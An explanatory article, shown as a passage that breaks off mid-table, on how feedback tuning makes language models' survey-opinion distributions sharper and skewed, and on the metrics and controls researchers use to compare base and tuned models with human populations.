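# How Human-Feedback Tuning Changes the Diversity and Sharpness of Language Models' Opinions

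## What an opinion distribution is and how feedback tuning works

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. If the text is a survey question, the model gives a probability to each answer, and researchers call this set of probabilities its opinion distribution. The term also refers to the shares of a human population that choose each answer. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, much of which has traditionally relied on people's judgements of its answers. On questions that divide people, the assistant usually puts far more probability on a single answer than the base model did, and its opinion distribution often matches those of real populations less well.

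Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established the usual way to measure this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and recorded the probability that each of nine models assigned to each answer. They use "opinions" as shorthand, without assuming that the models hold any. Suppose pollsters ask how much easy access to guns contributes to violence. The percentages below are invented but show the typical pattern.

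| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Base model | 30 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Tuned model | 3 | 95 | 1 | 1 |

### Sharpness, skew and wording

Sharpness is how strongly a distribution concentrates on one answer. It is usually measured by entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the answers, where p is the probability of each answer. With four answers, entropy is 2 bits when all are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability, so low entropy means high sharpness. The population in the table has an entropy of 1.86 bits, the base model 1.98 and the tuned model 0.35.

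Skew is a shift of the answers toward the views of a particular group, and it can occur with or without sharpening. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 4, the average is 2.02 for the population, 2.00 for the tuned model and 2.33 for the base model. Judged by averages alone, the tuned model is the better match, but it almost never chooses anything other than "a fair amount", while 70% of people did. By contrast, reversing the population's row to 12, 18, 30 and 40 would produce a heavy skew with no change in entropy.

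Real models often show skew and sharpness together. Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback had moved toward the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, also expressed approval of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%. This result shows skew because the answer leans in a liberal direction, and sharpness because nearly all the probability is on that one answer.

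The two can also move in opposite directions. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer World Values Survey questions in the role of individual respondents from twelve countries. She measured spread as the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 matches people and 0 means the model's answers are all the same. Training an already tuned model further on survey responses made its answers more accurate but less varied. Its average error fell from 0.95 to 0.78 points on the answer scale, and its spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

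Variety of wording is different from variety of opinion. A model can lose either one without the other, for example by taking the same side every time in different words, but in practice it often loses both. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer Pew's economic questions in free text, as if in an interview, and had another model sort each reply into one of the survey's answer options. The post-trained models' sorted answers were further from people's answers than their base models' were. The post-trained models' wording was also 8 to 14 times more alike, compared by pairs of adjacent words.

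It is easy to mistake differences in style for differences in content, and Parikh (2026) describes nearly doing so in *The One-Word Census*. A pilot study scored free-form answers by how far apart they were in a numerical representation of text. By that score, the model ernie-4.5 seemed to have the most unusual content, but most of the distance came from its long-windedness and formatting. When limited to one word per answer, the same model was in the more conformist half of a panel of 105, and every answer it gave was also given by at least one other model. Parikh therefore used one-word answers throughout. When asked to name a tree, the panel said "oak" 95% of the time, a figure that phrasing cannot affect.

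### What next-word prediction rewards

A base model spreads its answers because of how training scores its predictions. At each word of the training text, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of these penalties, which is called the cross-entropy.

Suppose a question appears a hundred times in the training text, with nothing to distinguish one occurrence from another, and seventy writers answer "yes" and thirty answer "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.88 bits per answer. At a probability of 0.5, the average penalty is 1.00 bits. At 0.99, it is 2.00 bits, because each of the thirty "no" answers adds a penalty of 6.6 bits. The model therefore scores worse if it favors the majority answer more strongly than the text does.

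Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the general form. Write q for the distribution in the text and p for the model's distribution. Then

cross-entropy(q, p) = entropy(q) + KL(q‖p).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can reduce the penalty only by bringing p closer to q.

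In *Position*, a paper on how AI systems might serve people with different values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) write that cross-entropy encourages a model to give each answer in proportion to the number of internet users who wrote it. The procedures that turn base models into assistants do not. They describe the match under cross-entropy as a good approximation, because repeated passes over the same text, or hints in the text about the answer, can make it inexact.

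Even where the approximation holds, the proportions depend on how much each person has written. Someone who has posted about guns a thousand times is counted a thousand times, while people who have never posted are left out. Pollsters weight their respondents to correct for this sort of imbalance, but next-word prediction has no such correction.

Base models also don't reproduce any known population especially well when they answer a questionnaire. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' answers to a US census survey with those of the whole country and individual states. The models' answers were far closer to a uniform spread, with every option equally likely, than to any of these populations. In Ziaei's study, the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a spread ratio of 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models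 Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models exactly which proportions to produce over repeated calls, so the test didn't depend on whose opinions the models should reflect. Asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the tuned model GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. Three smaller base models came closer to their targets on average than their tuned versions did, but all three failed on both of the uneven five-way targets. Some of a base model's breadth is therefore noise, and tuning that removed only this noise would be an improvement.

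Parikh tested whether the tuned models' favourite answers were simply the most common words in the training text. If answers were drawn from the panel's own answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in large collections of text, the winning answer would have an average share of 12%. Its actual share was 63%. The most frequent word won in only 14 of 96 categories. The test is rough, since how often "oak" appears in print is not how often people write it when asked for a tree, but the gap is large.

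### From base model to assistant

The standard method dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common in text. After SFT it answers "Paris". The penalty is the same cross-entropy as before, but counted only on the answers.

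SFT therefore still rewards matching the proportions in the training data, but this data is much smaller and more uniform. If nearly every example that touches on politics has the same careful, balanced tone, the model minimizes cross-entropy by using that tone nearly always when it discusses politics. A model can therefore become sharper at this stage, before people have compared any answers.

Next, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formal account of this step, in which the feedback comes from a human whose desires fit a single reward function, with random noise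 added. That account does not separately represent two raters who want different things.

A reward model then learns to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output one number, the reward r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which holds that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

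P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 0.85, and if 95% do, it is 2.94. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the odds. The size of the gap still reflects how much raters disagreed, and its effect depends on how the next step uses it.

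That step is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this can end in nonsense that happens to score well, so developers add a cost for drifting away from the reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is to maximise

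E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

that is, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets it pursue reward. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

This objective has no term for the shares of a population that hold each opinion. Only the penalty depends on a set of proportions, and those are the reference model's. The penalty also stays finite when the new model drops an answer, because the divergence averages over the new model's outputs, whereas next-word prediction averages over a fixed body of text. If the reference model says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and the new model says only "yes", the divergence is about half a bit, which is then multiplied by β. Under next-word prediction, giving zero probability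 to an answer that 30% of writers gave would incur an unlimited penalty. How far the optimum of the objective moves toward the favoured answer depends on β and on the reward gap, as a later section derives.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra: at the optimum, the reward of an answer equals β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], apart from a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels out of any comparison. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs of answers:

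−log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

Here y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers' probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, and it falls as that margin shifts in favor of the chosen answer. Lambert notes that in practice both answers' probabilities can fall, with the rejected one's falling further, and that it is unclear where the freed probability goes.

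### How much of post-training is human feedback

Human feedback makes up less of feedback tuning than the name suggests. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training" today. InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million SFT examples, mostly generated by other language models. It then used about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Later recipes use much more of that last kind of training, and several add a stage in which the model learns to match the word probabilities of specialised teacher models.

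Models now also make many of the comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the early large-scale example, in which a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Much of the shift is due to cost. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Leading companies still value human comparisons highly, though they publish little about how they use them.

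A difference between a base model and its tuned version thus reflects the whole tuning pipeline, and attributing it to the human raters requires further evidence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three lines of the open Olmo 3 models and found that the same training method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the data. Jang and colleagues also tested the tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions SFT but not RLHF. Its output differed from the requested proportions by an average of 0.45 on a distance scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for its base model.

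## How a model's opinions are measured and compared with a population's

To test whether tuning moves a model away from public opinion, researchers need three distributions of answers: the population's, the base model's and the tuned model's. The first comes from polls. Researchers have to extract the other two from the models, and the method they choose can change which model looks closer to the population.

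### Extracting a distribution

The method that takes the least computation needs only one pass through the model. The researcher writes out a question with options lettered A to D, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads off the probability that each letter is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The four probabilities add up to less than 1 because every other token has some probability, so the researcher discards the others and rescales the four to add up to 1. Santurkar and colleagues used this first-token method, and many later researchers copied it.

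The method suits base models, for which a letter is a natural continuation of "Answer:". A tuned model may begin with "Sure" or with a refusal. If it gives A 1.5% and B 0.5%, rescaling turns these into 75% and 25%, although 98% of the time the reply would have started some other way. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked how often the most probable letter matched the answer that a tuned model actually wrote. They put 414 opinion questions to six models, each in ten shuffled orders. The two answers differed up to 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat, but the figure fell to 13% for the 70B version. The 7B model declined to answer about half the questions, which explains part of the mismatch, but much of it remains when refusals are excluded. The prompt's formatting could also outweigh the question's content. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: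 C", the 70B model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time.

In five of the six models, the written answers changed less than the first-token answers when the order was shuffled, which suggests that the sharpness of tuned models is not an artefact of the measurement method.

The alternative is to sample many free-text replies and have a judge sort them, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did. This is slower and introduces two kinds of error. First, the judge makes mistakes; theirs agreed with a human annotator on 74% of replies. Second, a limited number of replies adds noise. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, calculated that 30 answers drawn from exactly the right distribution would still differ from it by an average total variation distance of 0.115. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences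 between two sets of shares. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two sets identical.

A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. Meister and colleagues compared this with the other approaches on surveys of Americans, surveys of other countries and a new poll about books. GPT-4's average distance from the groups' real answers was 0.550 when measured by first-token probabilities and 0.229 when measured by stated percentages. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than this baseline by the first method and much better by the second.

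Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, ran a larger comparison of eight methods, using ten tuned models and 32 million simulated answers. In two German election surveys, asking for percentages reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 and 0.30 relative to first-token probabilities. In an American election survey, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They also presented the answer options with and without letters, and in forward and reverse order. Among models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token answers to the different layouts had an agreement score of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.76 when the models wrote freely and then classified what they had written.

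However, a model can correctly report that 30% of people hold a view without ever expressing that view itself, so stated percentages can't show whether tuning narrows a model's own answers. That evidence has to come from first-token probabilities or sampled replies, and sampled replies are the safer choice for tuned models.

### Measures of spread and distance

Suppose people's answers to a survey question are split 30, 40, 20 and 10% across a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a tuned model assigns the same options 2, 96, 1 and 1%. A uniform guesser, which uses no information about the question or the people, assigns each option 25%.

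Entropy, the measure of sharpness from the previous section, is 1.85 bits for the people, 0.30 for the tuned model and 2 for the guesser. The maximum entropy for n options is log₂ n, which grows with n, so researchers often divide by it. This normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1 on any question, and here it is 0.92, 0.15 and 1 respectively.

Entropy does not depend on the order of the options, so a population split evenly between the two ends of the scale has the same entropy as one split evenly between the two middle options. The spread ratio does depend on order. With the options numbered 1 to 4, the standard deviation is 0.94 for the people and 0.26 for the tuned model, so the tuned model's spread ratio is 0.28, while the guesser's is 1.19. A ratio near 1 does not by itself show that a model matches the people. A model that gave the first and third options 50% each would have a ratio of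 1.06 but would never give the people's most common answer.

Ziaei calculated the ratio separately for each question in each country and then averaged the results, so that differences between countries would not count as variety within them. In her main tests, each simulated respondent gave only the model's most probable answer. A model that assigned 60% probability to the same answer for every respondent would therefore have shown no spread. To check whether this lowered the ratios, she drew answers at random from the full distributions of two models, and their ratios rose by only 0.01 and 0.03.

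Her data also show why accuracy at predicting individuals is a poor substitute for these measures. Always giving the most common answer for each country and question would have matched 63% of respondents, more than any of her sixteen models did, but that strategy has a spread ratio of zero.

To compare a whole distribution with a population's, most opinion studies use the 1-Wasserstein distance. Think of each distribution as a pile of earth on the points of the scale. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps it travels. On an ordered scale there is a shortcut, which is to add up the absolute differences between the cumulative shares:

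W = |0.30 − 0.02| + |0.70 − 0.98| + |0.90 − 0.99| = 0.28 + 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.65.

The largest possible distance on a scale with N options is N − 1, when everyone is at one end and the model is at the other. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by N − 1 and subtract the result from 1, so a distance of 0.65 on a four-option scale gives a similarity of 1 − 0.65/3 = 0.78. Their representativeness score is the average similarity over all questions. They leave refusals out of this calculation and compare them separately, because "refused" has no place on the scale.

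They chose this distance because many alternatives ignore how far apart two answers are. If everyone answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be one step off, and a model that always answered "not at all" would be three steps off. Total variation distance would be 1 for both models.

The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores order in the same way, which makes it suitable for options with no natural order, such as political parties. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

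JS(P, Q) = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)].

KL is the divergence introduced in the previous section. Comparing each distribution with the average of the two keeps the result finite even when one of them gives an option zero probability. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1.

| | Entropy (bits) | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance | Similarity | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
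| People | 1.85 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned model | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Uniform guesser | 2.00 | 1.19 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

### The uniform guesser

The guesser beats the tuned model on both distances, even though the tuned model picks the most common answer and the guesser would answer every question the same way. This is the main objection to comparing base and tuned models by their distance from survey results. A base model might score well because it has learned how opinion divides or only because its answers are noisy, as the previous section described, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

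The guesser has an advantage only when people disagree. If their answers split 85, 10, 3 and 2%, its similarity would drop to 0.57, while a model that put 96% on the first option would score about 0.95. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, found a similar pattern in real models, with base models generally more accurate where people disagreed and tuned models where people agreed. Base models' advantage on divisive questions could come from capturing disagreement well, but mere guessing would also produce it.

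*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* makes the most thorough case for the sceptical reading. The researchers used the first-token method to ask 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the census survey behind the paper's near-uniform result. People's answers are split much more evenly on some of these questions than on others. Respondents divide almost equally by sex, for example, but most of those asked whether they gave birth in the past year answer no. The entropy of the base models' answers hardly changed from question to question and depended instead on the size of the model.

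The letters labelling the answer options largely explained these results. All the models had some bias for or against whichever option was labelled A, and the smaller ones often chose the same letter almost every time. The bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. To remove it, the researchers shuffled the options and averaged each model's answers over the different orders. The base models' normalised entropy was then about 1 on every question, whatever their size, meaning their answers were spread almost evenly across the options. The tuned models' entropy varied more between questions, but their answers weren't reliably closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the closest match, was nearer to the census than to a uniform spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

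This also offers a different explanation for why a model seems to represent some groups better than others. A model whose answers are nearly uniform will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Within their categories, these groups give the answers closest to uniform. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched badly, are among the furthest from uniform.

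The census questions ask about personal circumstances such as sex, income and health insurance. A model that isn't answering for a particular person has little reason to prefer one option, so an even spread across the options is weaker evidence of how it would answer questions about guns or abortion. However, in the opinion surveys the researchers checked, a group's apparent match with the model was also linked to the entropy of the group's answers.

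Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options can hide how sharp those answers are. A model that always picks the option labelled A has zero entropy on any single prompt, which is as sharp as a distribution can be. Averaged over every order of four options, its answers come out at 25% each, and its normalised entropy is 1. In general, the entropy after averaging equals the average entropy within each order plus a term for how much the order affects the answer. High entropy after averaging can therefore come from a model that spreads its probability across the options within each order, or from one that always picks the same letter. The entropy within each order distinguishes the two, so a study of sharpness needs to report both entropies.

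A question's wording can also affect the measurement. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) altered questions from Pew's American Trends Panel in ways that have well-known effects on people's answers. One change turned a neutral question into "Wouldn't you agree that...?", which draws more agreement from people. Others replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", reversed the options, or added or removed a middle or "don't know" option. As a control, the paper used misspellings that don't change people's answers. This produced 2,578 pairs of questions, and each of nine models answered each version 50 times.

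Llama 2's base models were more likely than its chat models to change their answers when the wording changed in ways that sway people, but the chat models reacted more to misspellings. In 29 comparisons where misspelling had a significant effect on both versions of a model, the effect was larger for the chat version in 23, and it was 81% larger on average. The chat models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two.

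No model reacted to all five kinds of change as people do, and a good match with survey results didn't predict human-like reactions. For example, two versions of GPT-3.5 had nearly the same representativeness score but reacted to the changes quite differently. So if a base model and a tuned model answer one fixed wording differently, the gap may partly reflect how each reacts to that wording.

### Controls

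Shuffling the options removes the advantage of a letter or position the model favours. This matters more for some models than for others. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 12B's Wasserstein distance varied only between 0.267 and 0.285 when the options in four-option opinion questions were reordered. Shuffling has a drawback on ordered scales, because the people surveyed saw "a great deal" next to "a fair amount", and most shuffled versions break up that sequence. Ahnert and colleagues avoided this by using only the original order and its reverse.

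A uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability, tests the objection directly. If a base model is closer to people's answers than its tuned version is, but no closer than the baseline, its lead may be due to noise alone. If it also beats the baseline, its answers must reflect something about how people answer. The baseline has to be scored on the same questions and with the same distance, since its score depends on how divided people were. The result can also depend on the distance used. A model that often gets the exact shares wrong but puts the misplaced probability on neighbouring options does better by Wasserstein distance than by total variation.

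Letting a model answer in its own words removes the option letters. A model that doesn't understand a lettered list can still average 25% on each of four options when their order is shuffled, but confused free-text replies don't divide evenly among four opinions. Many would be unusable, and a study can report their share.

The most demanding control looks at differences between groups. Researchers can calculate the distance between every pair of groups in the human data, do the same for the model's answers, and see whether the pairs that are far apart among people are also far apart in the model. A uniform guesser gives Democrats and Republicans the same distribution, so the distance between them is zero. Random noise could produce gaps, but they would not tend to be largest where people disagree most. If the average gap is much larger in the model's answers than in the human data, those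 answers exaggerate how far the groups differ, even if they rank the pairs correctly. Grief-Albert and colleagues combined this comparison with free answers and a uniform baseline.

The scale also needs a realistic maximum, because even two samples from the same population rarely agree exactly. Ahnert and colleagues estimated this maximum by repeatedly comparing part of the human sample with the population's answers.

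### How answers go together

All of these measures score one question at a time, so a model can match the share of people who give each answer and still be wrong about which opinions people hold together. Suppose half of a population supports one policy and half supports another. If they are the same people, 50% support both. If the two opinions are unrelated, 25% do, and if each policy's supporters oppose the other policy, nobody does. A model that answers "yes" half the time to each question gets a perfect score in all three cases. The usual methods can't detect the difference because they ask each question in a fresh prompt, so nothing links one answer to the next.

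Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether a model that gets the shares of each answer right also gets the connections between answers right. They compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The first was to instruct it to answer as a member of the group. The second was to use OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts from forums associated with each group. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

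On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer to the survey than the instructed model was for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then used each group's average answers to calculate how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups. They did this for the survey and for each model, then correlated each model's results with the survey's, so that a perfect match would score 1. OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the instructed model 0.16, while two random halves of the human sample scored 0.999. When the researchers grouped the questions into twelve topics, OpinionGPT's score fell to about zero and the instructed model's rose to 0.24.

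OpinionGPT thus matched the shares better but the pattern of connections worse, although on single questions it was slightly closer on how strong the connections were. Both did poorly. The test used one small model and measured connections only between groups. It can show whether groups that value family more also respect authority more, but not whether the same individuals do both. Testing that requires a model to complete the whole questionnaire as one respondent.

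Studies that keep each simulated person's answers together find that answers to different questions correlate more strongly than real people's do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) audited language models as stand-ins for people on a 68-item questionnaire. The models simulated 100 of the 263 people in the study. The average correlation between items was 0.22 for all 263 people and 0.25 for those 100. The models' median was 0.36, and 42 of the 47 sets of simulated answers exceeded 0.25.

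*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) relates this excess correlation to an older finding about voters. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people's opinions are only loosely connected, and that consistent ideologies are found mainly among the politically engaged. A simulated public whose answers are too strongly correlated has too many people who resemble committed partisans. Measuring the entropy or spread ratio of each question separately would not reveal this loss of diversity.

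Matching a population in this fuller sense means matching the probability of each complete set of answers, the target *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) adopts. The uniform guesser is too weak a baseline here. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit with the same human sample, uses two stronger ones. The first draws each answer independently from the real shares for that question, so it reproduces those shares but not the correlations between questions. The second is a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that reproduces both. The copula involves no language model, so a simulated population that does no better adds nothing beyond what the human correlations already provide.

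## What surveys show about base and tuned models

The first comparisons of base and tuned models, published in 2023 and 2024, found that tuned models gave sharper answers that were further from people's. Most of these studies relied on first-token probabilities and on distance measures that favor evenly spread answers. They couldn't show whether base models had learned more about public opinion or were just less certain. Newer studies partly separate these explanations.

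### The early comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues tested four base models and five tuned ones, all from OpenAI or AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. The models are long out of date, but later researchers still use the study's design and its question set, OpinionQA.

With the answer options shuffled, the four base models had representativeness scores between 0.80 and 0.81, and OpenAI's four tuned models scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

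The tuned model text-davinci-003 usually gave a single option a probability above 0.99. It could have scored badly because it chose unpopular answers, or because it chose popular ones and gave almost no probability to the rest. To find out which, the researchers made an exaggerated copy of each political group's answers by raising every answer's share to a very high power and rescaling. If 41% of a group choose one answer and 39% choose another, the exaggerated copy gives the first answer almost 100%. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the exaggerated answers of liberals and moderates but not to their real ones. A comparison of only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats.

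This study is also the source of the often repeated finding that feedback tuning moves models toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. The scores for individual groups show what the shift involved:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 |
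| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model was further than the base model from all six groups, including those people say it moved toward. It ended up closest to liberals, postgraduates and high earners because it lost less agreement with them than with the others. Sharpening reduces a model's agreement with any group whose members disagree among themselves, while skew affects which groups it loses most agreement with. The base model's apparent closeness to poorer people may also be partly due to how evenly divided their answers are, as described in the previous section.

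The pattern held for OpenAI's models but not for AI21's. AI21's tuned model scored 0.801 with shuffled options, against 0.809 for its base version, and the groups it matched best were much the same. It did show a slight skew, as its score with very conservative people fell from 0.805 to 0.778 while its score with very liberal people hardly changed. OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002, which came from the base model code-davinci-002 rather than davinci. Some of the gap between davinci and text-davinci-003 may therefore reflect differences between the two base models.

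The tuned models were clearly closer to people in one respect, their use of the "Refused" option in Pew's lists. People chose it 1.5% of the time, and three of OpenAI's tuned models gave it between 2 and 4% of their probability. The base models gave it between 13 and 21%, not far from the 20% that random choice would give it on a list of five, which is further evidence that some of their spread was noise.

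In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method beyond the United States. They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and gave it to one Anthropic model tuned with RLHF and Constitutional AI. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were translated into Russian, its answers were still not closest to those of Russians.

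On some questions, the model was far more certain than any country's public. When asked, for example, whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

Durmus and colleagues did not test the base version of this model, so their results can't show that tuning caused its sharpness or its Western skew. Most of its original training text was in English, which could account for much of the skew. They did compare versions with different amounts of RLHF, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. They did not report whether RLHF affected sharpness.

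Sorensen and colleagues made the missing comparison using 741 of the same questions, which both Americans and Japanese people had answered. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between people's answers and those of base and tuned models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.43 before tuning to 0.56 after. The results for Japan and Germany were similar.

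They then tested how much of the base models' advantage came from spread alone. For each question, they randomly shuffled a model's probabilities among the answer options, which preserves the entropy but removes any connection between the probabilities and the content of the options. The table gives the distances from Americans' answers before and after shuffling.

| Models | Base | Tuned | Base, scrambled | Tuned, scrambled |
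|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 family | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Scrambling moved every model further from people, so all of them had learned something about which answers are popular. But even with its answers scrambled, and so unrelated to the question, the Llama 2 7B base model was closer to Americans (0.51) than the unscrambled tuned model (0.56). The same was true of Llama 2 13B, Gemma and Tulu. Scrambling also increased the distance for the tuned models at least as much as for their base models. Scrambling can move a sharp distribution further, so this doesn't prove that the tuned models contained as much information about public opinion, but it gives no evidence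 that they contained less.

The paper's entropy measurements show the same pattern. Americans' answers averaged 0.99. The base models ranged from 1.19 to 1.40, so they were too spread out, as was the base model in Ziaei's World Values Survey tests. The tuned models were too sharp, at 0.51 to 0.81, except for Alpaca, at 1.15. Alpaca and Tulu had received only supervised fine-tuning, so a large change like Tulu's doesn't require preference tuning.

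Sorensen and colleagues also used a 120-item personality questionnaire, where they found the one exception to their pattern. In the GPT-3 family, the distance from people's answers was 0.60 for the base model, davinci-002, and 0.44 for the tuned model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. This was also the only case in which the tuned model's answers had more entropy than the base model's. They advise caution here because OpenAI had not said whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was tuned from davinci-002.

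### Newer models answering in their own words

A fairer test must compare each tuned model with its own base version, avoid lettered options, and include a check that a uniform guess would fail. Grief-Albert and colleagues met all three conditions in August 2026, using three pairs of open models (Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B) and 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality.

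Each model gave 100 free-text replies to every question, under seven conditions. The prompt didn't describe the respondent in one condition, and in the other six it described them as a Democrat, a Republican, very liberal, very conservative, upper-income or Protestant. For the base models, the prompt was the start of an interview, which the model continued. In the Democrat condition, the interview included an earlier exchange in which the participant said "I am a Democrat."

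The researchers instead told the tuned models to play a survey participant. When they specified no group, they also asked for replies that "reflect the full range of American opinion". They set the tuned models' sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes less likely words more likely to be chosen. Both that request and the temperature encouraged varied answers.

In this task, which the researchers call emulation, the model answers as one respondent at a time, and they add up the answers to get the population's distribution. They compared emulation with estimation, in which the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average errors over the seven conditions. Lower numbers mean a closer match to people.

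| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
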